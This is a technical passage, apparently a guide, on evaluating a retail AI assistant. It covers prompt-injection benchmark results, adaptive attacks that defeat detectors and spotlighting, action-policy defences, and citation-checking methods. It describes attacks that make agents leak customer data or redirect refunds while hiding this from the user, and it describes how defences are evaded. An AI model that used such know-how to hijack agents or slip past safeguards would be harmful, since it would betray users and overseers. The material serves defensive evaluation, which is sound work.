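AgentBeats showed the value of held-out scenarios for testing attacks. Two teams' rankings changed by at least 13 places between the public scenarios and the held-out ones. The team that fell had built a system to recognise the type of scenario and choose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had used methods that didn't depend on the scenario. A defence tuned to known cases could also do worse on new ones.

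It is better to hold out whole tasks, goals or wording families than to pick cases at random from the 4,000, because a randomly chosen case might differ from a familiar one only in its position. *SearchInject* (2026) used separate questions and separate attack categories to train a defence, set its threshold and test it. It did not establish that the source documents were also separate, which is easy to overlook when several questions lead to the same page.

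If the shop held out five tasks and one wording family, 15 × 10 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 cases would remain for everyday use. The other 1,600 would contain a new task or a new wording, and 200 of them would contain both. A much higher attack success rate on the held-out cases would suggest that staff had fitted the defences to the everyday ones. Once staff have studied a held-out failure to fix it, that case belongs in the everyday set and the shop needs a new held-out case to replace it.

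The shop should run the suite again after each change to the model, the instructions or the index. A new model may respond differently to every wording. A small edit to the instructions can make the assistant more willing to act without asking. *Render Before Reading* describes an edit intended to do this. Changes to the index are easier to forget, but deleting an old help page could let a planted ticket into the top results.

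Running all 4,000 cases for every new help page would be excessive. The shop could run a few hundred each night, including every case in which an attack has ever succeeded, and save the full suite for a new model or a change to the tools. It should use the same cases before and after each change, since two random samples might give different results even if the assistant behaved the same. The shop can also run the unchanged system twice to see how much the results vary. If 12 cases give different results between those runs, then 12 different results after an update are no evidence that the update made the assistant worse.

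## What injection tests have found and how far to trust the scores

The shop can't run its own injection tests until it has an assistant, so it has to rely on published scores when choosing a model. Many recent scores are based on attacks from public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses.

### Gray Swan's public contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the results of a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered assistants with tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. A participant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, to try to make it take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the attempt counted only if the agent's final answer also hid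 what had happened from the user.

Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% against assistants with tools, like the shop's, and 2.5% against coding agents. A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only about half as often.

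Successful attacks rose in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to find, even in the strongest models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, warns that a 0.5% success rate matters because an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. But the rate applies only to texts that carry an attack. If ten of the shop's emails carried one each day, and their senders were as skilled as the contestants, about one attack would succeed every 20 days.

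The contest paper calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. Contestants did have unusual advantages, since they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed. But the rule about hiding the attack lowers the rates, so "upper bound" is too strong for the shop's purposes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about half of those. The 16% figure is more useful to the shop, because emailing a customer's address to a stranger does harm whether or not the assistant mentions it.

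The way the organisers counted attempts also lowers the rates. Contestants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The organisers counted all the others as failures. Dividing the successes by submitted attempts gives an overall rate of 12.8% instead of 3.2%. That is too high for a typical attempt, since people presumably submitted the ones that seemed to have worked.

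### Why one model can have five different scores

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built. Together with the contest, they give five figures for the same model:

| Test | What the score measures | Claude Opus 4.5 |
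|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Public contest | Share of scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Rerun of 2,679 successful contest attacks | Share that worked on this model | 2.5% |
| Shade, one attempt | Chance of success | 4.7% |
| Shade, 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success | 63.0% |

The scores vary partly because the tests count different things. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and failed 99.5% of the time, but they still broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The share of scenarios broken matters more if the shop has a determined attacker, and the failure rate per attempt matters more if it mostly receives attacks sent to thousands of companies.

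The attackers also differed in skill. The contest's average includes attempts by people with little experience, while Shade improves through training. Shade succeeded about nine times as often per attempt as the contest's attackers, even though its scenarios all involved coding, the setting in which the contest's models resisted attacks best overall.

The choice of attacks matters just as much, because a collection made up mostly of attacks on weak models will make a strong model look almost perfect. For the rerun, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and tried them on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

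A test suite built from public attacks can therefore mislead. To avoid helping criminals, the organisers published only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on the Qwen model and failed on every closed model in the contest. If the shop's assistant ran on one of those closed models, the shop would learn almost nothing from a score of zero against these attacks.

### Claude Opus 5 and repeated attempts

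Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a newer set of Gray Swan attacks. The set has 28 new scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or making a payment. Contestants wrote the attacks, and the testers selected 1,130 that tended to work on several models.

The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once. The last column predicts this chance using the previous section's formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

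| Model | After one attempt | After 15 attempts | Predicted after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's figure after 15 attempts is about half the prediction, which suggests that its weakness was concentrated in some of the scenarios. If attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, more attempts would raise the success rate only in those six. The average would be 3.1% after one attempt and 19.4% after 15, close to what Anthropic reports.

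The gap for Opus 5 is less informative because its 0.2% is rounded. If the true rate were 0.15%, the formula would predict 2.2% after 15 attempts. Another of Anthropic's tests shows the unevenness more clearly. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer. With extended reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All of them were in the same scenario, so an attacker who found it would have succeeded 7.5% of the time. The shop can't tell from the average alone whether one of its own common tasks is as weak.

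Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and ran competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some. That difference didn't favour Claude, but the test may have favoured companies that took part in earlier contests, because Dziemian writes that Gray Swan gives each laboratory the attacks on its own models for use in training. The 28 scenarios were new, but some styles of attack may have been familiar.

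In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier says he thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. In Shade's coding test, for example, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.0% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, although at least one attack still worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

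### GPT-6 Astra on two sets of attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an average resistance to indirect injections of 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. The attacks in this test come from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models had *saturated* them, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to be useful in comparing models. Anthropic stopped using an older Gray Swan test for the same reason.

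Astra did less well on Gray Swan's attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% is higher than GPT-Red's results suggest. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 0.21% of attempts, which would give an attacker only a 3.1% chance over 15 attempts even if the attempts were independent. Gray Swan's attacks evidently work better on Astra than GPT-Red's do, perhaps because Astra was trained against GPT-Red and because Gray Swan's collection contains only attacks that have already fooled some model.

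Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the contest, while Anthropic used 1,130 from one. OpenAI's set was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on it and 20.0% on Anthropic's. If Astra's score fell proportionally on Anthropic's set, it would be about 6%, still worse than Opus 5's. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards switched on, while Anthropic tested Claude without them, so Astra's score for the model alone might be worse.

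### When the order of the models changes

Even tests by one company can rank its models differently. Anthropic also tested its models as web-browsing agents in 129 environments, against attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each environment. The table compares these results with those from the Gray Swan set, all with extended reasoning.

| Model | Gray Swan set, after 15 attempts | Browser, per attempt | Browser with safeguards, per attempt |
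|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 0% |

On the Gray Swan set, Mythos 5 was less than half as vulnerable as Sonnet 5, but in the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. A shop that picked Mythos 5 for its Gray Swan score could have made a bad choice if it then had the model read manufacturers' websites in a browser without safeguards.

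The safeguards in the last column are a detector that examines what tools return and a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. With both in place, the differences between the models disappeared. This is good evidence for checking actions as well as text. But even with scores of zero, the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as 2.3% if the 129 tested were a fair sample, by the same calculation as for the shop's suite.

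Scores also go out of date within months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer models in November, so the shop should look for results on the exact version it plans to use.

### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

The scores so far have mostly been for models, and those for separate defences, such as detectors and spotlighting, have been less reliable. Developers often tested these defences with static attacks, which were written before the defence existed. A defence can do well on such a test by reacting to the wording of those particular attacks.

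In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. According to a summary by Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, including more than 95% against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request after the outside text. They succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a trained model against which AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded in only 1.9% of cases. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

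Detectors can fail in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues tested Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect score on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of the attacks in another collection, and all of them after the attacks were adapted to the detector with a simple change.

These results are for very strong attackers. Ma and colleagues point out that Nasr and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the defence, access to the model's internal values and plenty of computing power, and that people often helped to write the attacks. Somebody who wants a false refund from the shop is unlikely to have all of that. On one set of news articles in *PIArena* (2026), an attack that used the model's internal values succeeded 86% of the time against SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injection, but only 63% of the time with no defence. An attacker can't read those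 values in a closed model, but might develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' benchmark, is a better guide to what an attacker with modest means could do. Its attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask. The attacker plants one text, sees only whether it works, and has a language model revise it a limited number of times. The researchers tested ten defences and five models this way.

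Five of the defences kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacks got past all of these except Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. PIGuard, a detector made for prompt injection, stopped every static attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

An attacker needs feedback to adapt, and the shop has some control over how much he gets. A stranger who tries to redirect a refund can see whether the money arrives, but not whether a detector, the model or an argument check stopped him. The shop shouldn't reveal this in an automatic reply. It could also watch for a run of similar failed attempts, which a static score doesn't take into account. Anthropic notes that its own tests give the attacker many tries at a known scenario, while in real use repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices.

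Tests described as "adaptive" vary greatly in strength. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so the 0.56% success rate against Opus 5 is for attacks adapted to its predecessors. An attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

### Low scores from ignoring documents

As earlier examples showed, a defence can also get a low attack success rate by making the assistant ignore outside text, so the shop should compare that rate with the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes. *ROPE* (2026) reports a test of PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini and AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. Without an attack, the assistant completed 65.8% of tasks with no defence and 44.5% with PIGuard. Adaptive attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time with no defence and 26.7% with PIGuard. PIGuard roughly halved the attack success rate, but the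 assistant completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks. PIGuard's original score of zero against static attacks reflected neither this loss nor the adaptive attacks that still succeeded.

The loss would probably be greater on tasks that depend on instructions in documents, as the AgentDyn results described earlier suggest. A shop comparing two defences should therefore check how each performs on open requests such as "please sort this out". These requests are also the easiest for attackers to exploit, so a defence is most needed on the same requests where ignoring the document would most reduce the system's usefulness.

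### Progent under adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether defences that check actions, instead of recognising attacks, would also fail when the attacker adapted. They ran Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs. Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack tailored to Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

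This result supports Progent, but the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% shouldn't count in its favour. An attacker who learns about a defence can still use the old attacks, so learning about it can't make their best attack weaker. The lower figure probably means the new attack was weak or the difference was due to chance. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template and didn't try an attack optimised with the model's internal values. They describe their result as consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but don't claim that it proves this.

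Ma and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because the attacker could revise his text, and Progent was the only one of the five low-scoring defences that held on GPT-4o-mini. In *ROPE*, however, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against Progent 3.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.4% with the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues also recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen image-recognition defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. A defence may therefore survive its first adaptive tests only because the attacks were too weak.

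Still, there is a reason to expect action checks to last longer than detectors. An attacker who beats a detector can request any action the assistant has tools for, but one who fools a model behind a policy still needs a harmful action that the policy allows. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measures separately how often the model is fooled and how often the attack gets past the policy. With the strictest policy in place, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's tool call in 84% of runs, but the policy let only 7.7% of attacks through, all from one task.

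In the same experiments, two simpler sets of argument checks let through 21% and 22% of attacks on the same model, so the choice of rules matters a lot. Spotlighting combined with a detector stopped the model from obeying any of the attacks, which looks better than any of the policies. The attacker in that study could pick the most effective of several families of attack for each defence, but Nasr and colleagues ran a harder test and beat spotlighting more than 95% of the time. The shop has more reason to trust the 7.7%, because it can examine the one task that failed and write a rule for it.

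## How citation checks compare an answer with its sources

A citation check compares the assistant's answer with the passages it cites. It can catch the assistant promising a customer a voucher that the shop doesn't offer. Limits on tools can't prevent such a promise because they don't control what the assistant writes.

The check measures *citation support*, which is whether a cited passage backs the claim attached to it. It doesn't establish that the model used the passage or that the passage is true, so a claim copied from a planted ticket can pass. A full check has five steps:

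1. Code confirms that each cited identifier exists and that the search returned that passage for this request.
2. Code confirms that any quoted text matches the source.
3. Software splits the answer into single claims.
4. A model judges whether the cited passages support each claim. It may be a general language model or an *entailment model*, which judges whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another.
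5. The software passes the answer, repairs a citation, removes a claim or declines to answer.

### Identifiers and quotations

Ordinary code can do the first two steps. To check identifiers, it looks up each cited passage in the list of passages that the search returned. Checking only that the passage exists would be too lenient, because the assistant could cite the shop's real warranty page without having retrieved it. The model would then have generated its answer without the page's text.

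Small models often fail to cite sources that exist in the collection. For *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), two people inspected responses written mostly by Llama 3.1 8B. About 40% of the responses cited a source that was invented or not in the collection.

A developer can also prevent these errors instead of checking for them. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents". The service splits each document into sentences, the model cites them in a fixed format, and software copies the cited text from the document. This covers the first two steps, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim. Willison calls the general approach "deterministic quoting", a term he credits to Matt Yeung, and says it was previously hard to build.

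*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that selects relevant sentences from a medical record. A language model writes a template, and software fills it with those exact sentences. This prevents misquotation, though the system can still select the wrong sentences.

If the model types the quotations itself, the developer has to decide how closely they must match the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four medical guidelines, instructing each model to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Their check ignored capitalization and formatting, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 69.0% of the quotations passed, but only 44.8% matched character for character. A strict rule would have rejected many quotations over trivial differences.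 Allowing an ellipsis is riskier, because one could replace "except sale items" in the shop's refund rule.

An exact quotation can still be too short to support the claim. In the same test, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a matching quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Most of the others had partial support. For example, one claim was that a patient should start taking aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, and the quotation gave the dose but not the week.

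When a judge looked for the missing evidence in everything Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the gap therefore came from poorly chosen quotations, not invented claims. GPT-5 mini, an older and lighter model, fully supported 78.3% of its claims with its own quotations, so the strongest model isn't necessarily the best at quoting. The shop could show customers the short quotation but run its check against the whole passage.

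### Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence can contain both a supported claim and an unsupported one. For example, the assistant might write that a refund will arrive within five working days and that the customer will get a £5 voucher, when the help page supports only the first claim. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits medical answers into single claims and tests each one separately.

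Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "It takes five days" must become "A refund takes five days". A model that rewrites claims this way can change their meaning, in which case the check tests something the assistant never wrote.

The software should also skip sentences that make no factual claim, such as an apology. Zhang and colleagues used a model for this, and it kept only 345 of Haiku's 792 sentences, partly because Haiku often put its evidence inside the citation markers and little was left to check after the software removed the markers. A shop should review the sentences its own filter skips, because an unsupported promise among them would never reach the judge.

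The software must also match citations to claims. Zhang and colleagues applied each citation only to the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and half of its claims had no citation under this rule. Applying each citation to several earlier claims would leave fewer claims without a citation, but could credit a claim with a source the model had cited for something else.

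### Citation recall and precision

Rashkin and colleagues developed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", under which a statement passes only if it is true based solely on the sources given for it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an automatic test. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions and usually treats each sentence of an answer as one claim.

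Let φ(passages, claim) be 1 if an entailment model finds that the passages support the claim, and 0 otherwise. A claim has a *citation recall* of 1 if it has at least one citation and

φ(all its cited passages together, claim) = 1

Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its claims.

*Citation precision* is a score for each citation. A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. It is irrelevant if

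φ(this passage alone, claim) = 0 and φ(the claim's other cited passages, claim) = 1

In other words, the passage alone doesn't support the claim, and the other passages support the claim without it. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose the assistant uses three sources to answer the customer whose parcel is missing. Passage A is the help page on refund times, which includes a promise of a full refund for lost parcels within five working days. Passage B is a past ticket in which a staff member gave somebody a £5 voucher. Record R shows that her order cost £40 and that the carrier has lost it.

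| Claim in the answer | Citations | Do they support it? | Claim's recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier has lost your parcel | R | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| You will get back £40 | A, R | Yes, together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The money will arrive within five working days | A | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| You will also get a £5 voucher | B | No | 0 | 0 of 1 |

The scores are

recall = 3 / 4 = 0.75

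precision = 4 / 5 = 0.8

The £40 claim needs both of its citations because the full refund policy is on the help page and the price is in the record. The voucher claim fails because giving one customer a voucher doesn't entitle another customer to one.

If the assistant had also cited the old ticket for the five-day claim, precision would have fallen to 4/6, or 0.67, with no change in recall. If it had left the voucher claim uncited, precision would have risen to 1, even though the promise would still be false. A shop that measured only precision would therefore reward the assistant for not citing sources for its weakest claims.

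How the software splits the answer into claims also affects both scores. If the last two claims were in one sentence and the check counted it as one claim, recall would be 2/3 and precision 3/5.

Gao and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human judgements. The two agreed 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the human judges could credit partial support, which the entailment model couldn't detect.

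### Claims that need a small inference

People also disagree about how much a reader may infer from a passage. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and two physicians agreed on 91.3% of 300 cited medical claims. Most disagreements involved a short inference. For example, a source advised against a drug for patients with a kidney score below 30, and the claim was that a patient who scored 72 needed no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

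The £40 claim also has to be inferred from two sources, so a strict judge might reject it. The shop couldn't tell from a plain pass or fail whether the judge had rejected the inference or found no evidence. *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) uses eight categories that separate explicit from implicit support, which would make the reason for a rejection easier to see.

A judge that checks only the cited passages can miss contradictory evidence elsewhere. If the shop had left an outdated page in its index, the assistant could cite that page for a ten-day refund and pass the check, even though the current page gave five days. *eTracer* (2026) links each sentence to both supporting and contradicting evidence. In a study of 30 people, participants noticed 51.9% of contradictions with these links, compared with 27.9% when the links led to whole documents. Showing them only supporting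 evidence didn't help. So the shop's check should compare each claim with every passage the search returned.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

The model can add citations as it writes, or software can add them to a finished draft. Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets. They measured *coverage*, the share of a dataset's correct sources that appear in the response, and *correctness*, a single score that combines citation precision and recall. To score correctness, they compared the citations with the dataset's list of correct sources instead of using an entailment model.

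The table shows the results for the most elaborate method of each type:

| Dataset | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 77% |

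Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes work. Their results support this more clearly for coverage than for correctness. Among simpler methods that only searched and then prompted the model, citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets but lower correctness on three. It is also hard to explain why, on ALCE, a method that added citations without any search scored 88% for correctness, more than twice the score of any method that searched. Nearly all the results are for one small model, so the shop shouldn't choose a design from this table alone.

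Gao and colleagues found that citation recall on one set of questions was 74% when ChatGPT read the passages first and cited them as it wrote, but only 27% when it answered from memory and software then attached the closest passage. The answers from memory were often correct, but they didn't resemble any passage closely enough for the software to find a good match.

For the shop, it matters most that the model reads the passages before it writes, because it can't recall the shop's refund policy from training. The assistant could cite sources as it writes, and a second pass could then add missing citations. *MedCite* (2025) combines these two approaches for medical questions and reports better citations than earlier methods.

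### How often a flag is right

A check that makes few mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms, as with the injection detectors discussed earlier. Suppose 5% of the assistant's claims are unsupported, and the judge catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of supported claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are unsupported and the judge flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 supported claims. The share of flags that are right is

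40 / (40 + 95) = 30%

The check is still useful because only ten of the 865 claims it leaves unflagged are unsupported, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of all claims before the check. But deleting every flagged claim would remove more than two supported claims for every unsupported one.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five verifiers with human labels on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages. The judge in this example is better than those verifiers. The last column applies the verifiers' error rates to the shop, again assuming that 5% of its claims are unsupported.

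| Verifier | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 22% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% | 7% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 97% | 75% | 6% |

Most of these differences come from how strict each verifier is, not from how well it distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues also calculated the chance that each verifier would score a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. It was 88% for AttrScore, 87% for GPT-4o and 90% for the DeBERTa model. A shop could therefore get similar results from any of the three by adjusting the score at which it flags a claim.

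Judges newer than GPT-4o seem better. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V4-flash's judgments of 70 claims with those of two team members. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.86 between the model and one person, 0.81 between the model and the other, and 0.85 between the two people. GPT-5.5's 91.3% agreement with physicians also suggests progress, though it was measured on medical claims and Goo and colleagues used scientific ones.

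Even so, rare errors are hard to flag reliably. GPT-5.5's overall rate of disagreement with the physicians was 8.7%. If a judge wrongly flagged supported claims at that rate but caught every unsupported one, only 38% of its flags in the shop's example would be correct.

### Choosing a threshold

Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from examples. People label n unsupported claims, and the verifier gives each one a score, with lower scores meaning weaker support. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

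k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of unsupported claims the shop is willing to miss. With 99 examples and α at 0.1, k is 90, so the software flags any claim that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest example. This catches at least 90% of new unsupported claims on average, whichever verifier the shop uses, provided the new claims resemble the examples.

The researchers first set a threshold using easy examples, in which each claim was paired with an irrelevant passage from the same scientific paper. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims, but it caught only 37% in a harder set, where the cited passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim. The shop would therefore need examples like the voucher promise, which cites a ticket about a lost parcel, as well as claims paired with pages about something else. Setting the threshold on harder examples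 restores the catch rate but gives staff more flags to review.

The strictness of a verifier can also distort published results. On the same answers from AI research assistants, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% across the five verifiers. When Goo and colleagues compared three of the verifiers on 300 cited sentences, 60–80% of the citations that one verifier flagged passed another.

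In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) report a much worse result for medical answers. They gave four models 500 questions, retrieved three or five research abstracts for each, and used a DeBERTa entailment model to check whether each citation supported its sentence. Only 27–41% of citations passed, and the share fell when they retrieved more abstracts. Giving the models the correct documents improved the answers but barely improved the citations, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how models cite rather than from the search.

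The low figures may partly reflect a strict verifier. The DeBERTa model that Goo and colleagues tested accepted only 25% of supported claims, so only 25% of citations would have passed even if all of them had been good. The verifier in *VERICITE* can't have been that strict, since up to 41% of citations passed, but without its error rates we can't tell how many of the rejected citations were unsupported. The comparison between retrieved and correct documents is more reliable because the same verifier was used for both.

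### What a commercial grounding check returns

A company can buy the judging step as a service. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes a finished answer and a set of source texts, which it calls facts. It returns the answer's claims, the parts of the sources that support them, and a support score from 0 to 1.

Google says the score "loosely approximates" the fraction of claims that the service found support for, so it is closer to citation recall than to a probability that the answer is true. The shop's worked answer would score about 0.75 if the service judged all four claims correctly. An answer with three correct claims and one harmless unsupported remark would score about the same, so the shop should check the individual claims before deciding what to do.

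The developer can also set a citation threshold from 0 to 1. A higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. The Japanese version of Google Cloud's guide lists a default of 0.6. The guide's description of the threshold doesn't link it to a particular error rate, so the shop would have to measure the error rate on its own answers.

Anthropic's feature guarantees where the quoted text came from, while Google's service estimates whether the sources support the answer, so a shop could use both.

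### Repairing, removing or declining

When the check flags a claim, the software can first look for a better source. Goo and colleagues use a keyword search to rank the other passages the model received, then run the verifier on the best match before changing the citation. On questions about research papers, the keyword search ranked the correct passage first 69% of the time. The second verifier check is needed because a passage that contradicts a claim often uses the same words as one that supports it.

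This repair works only if a supporting passage exists. In answers from actual research assistants, Goo and colleagues found that most claims truly unsupported by their citations had no support in any other available passage. Their software marks such claims for a person to review instead of deleting them.

The shop's assistant can't wait for a review in the middle of a chat, so it could delete the voucher promise and send the other three claims. But if the judge wrongly rejected a sentence saying that sale items are excluded, deleting it would leave an answer that promises refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. After deleting a claim, the software should check that the answer is still accurate and addresses the question.

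Declining to answer is the most cautious choice, but it is expensive if one flag is enough to trigger it. With a 10% false-alarm rate, an answer with four supported claims has a

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The shop would turn away a third of the customers for whom it had a perfectly good answer. It could decline only when the flagged claim is essential to the answer, such as whether the customer will get a refund at all.

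Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, studied how well a system can decide when to answer. For each question, the system produces an answer and a prediction of whether the passages support it. Their measures differ from ALCE's:

precision = supported answers the system accepted / all answers it accepted

recall = supported answers the system accepted / all questions the passages could answer

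Suppose the shop receives 100 questions and its pages can answer 80 of them. The assistant accepts 70 of its own answers, and the passages support 63 of those. Precision is 63/70, or 90%, and recall is 63/80, or 79%. Rejecting a good answer lowers recall as much as giving a bad answer to an answerable question, because the customer gets no supported answer in either case.

The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on about 11,000 factual questions. Checking whether the passages supported an answer after it was written worked better than asking beforehand whether they were sufficient. A plausible reason is that a model can misread passages that contain the answer. Telling the model to say it didn't know worked almost as well for the largest models, but this method has no threshold to adjust, so a shop couldn't use it alone to be more careful about refunds than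 about delivery areas.

Filice and colleagues also measured how accurate the answers were when the system could decline, averaging over every possible share of questions answered. For Llama 3 8B on one set of general questions, the average was 67.3% when the decision to answer depended only on the model's confidence. Adding a check of the passages before the answer raised it to 70.1%, and a check of the finished answer raised it to 74.3%. Both checks contributed to a combined score, so the system could still answer without support from the passages if the model was confident enough. A shop would have to remove that exception for questions about its own policies.

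Instead of declining, a system can try to answer another way. One option is to replace doubtful answers with ones from the model's memory. This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by about 10% on a set of medical questions, where the retrieved passages lacked the answer half the time. Most models gained little or nothing on the other two datasets, where the passages usually contained the answer. Answering from memory would suit the shop poorly, because a model without the help pages could only guess at the refund policy. Passing doubtful questions to a larger model would be more useful, provided it received the same passages and its answer went through the same check.

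These experiments used questions with one short, correct answer. A reply about a lost parcel can be partly right, so the shop would have to decide which missing facts justify withholding it. If the sources support the refund but not the date, the assistant could confirm the refund and ask staff for the date.

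## What a correct citation does not prove

A cited passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use the passage to write the claim. Whether the model did use it is called *citation faithfulness*. The passage can also be false, or come from someone with no authority to make the rule it contains.

### Whether the model used the passage

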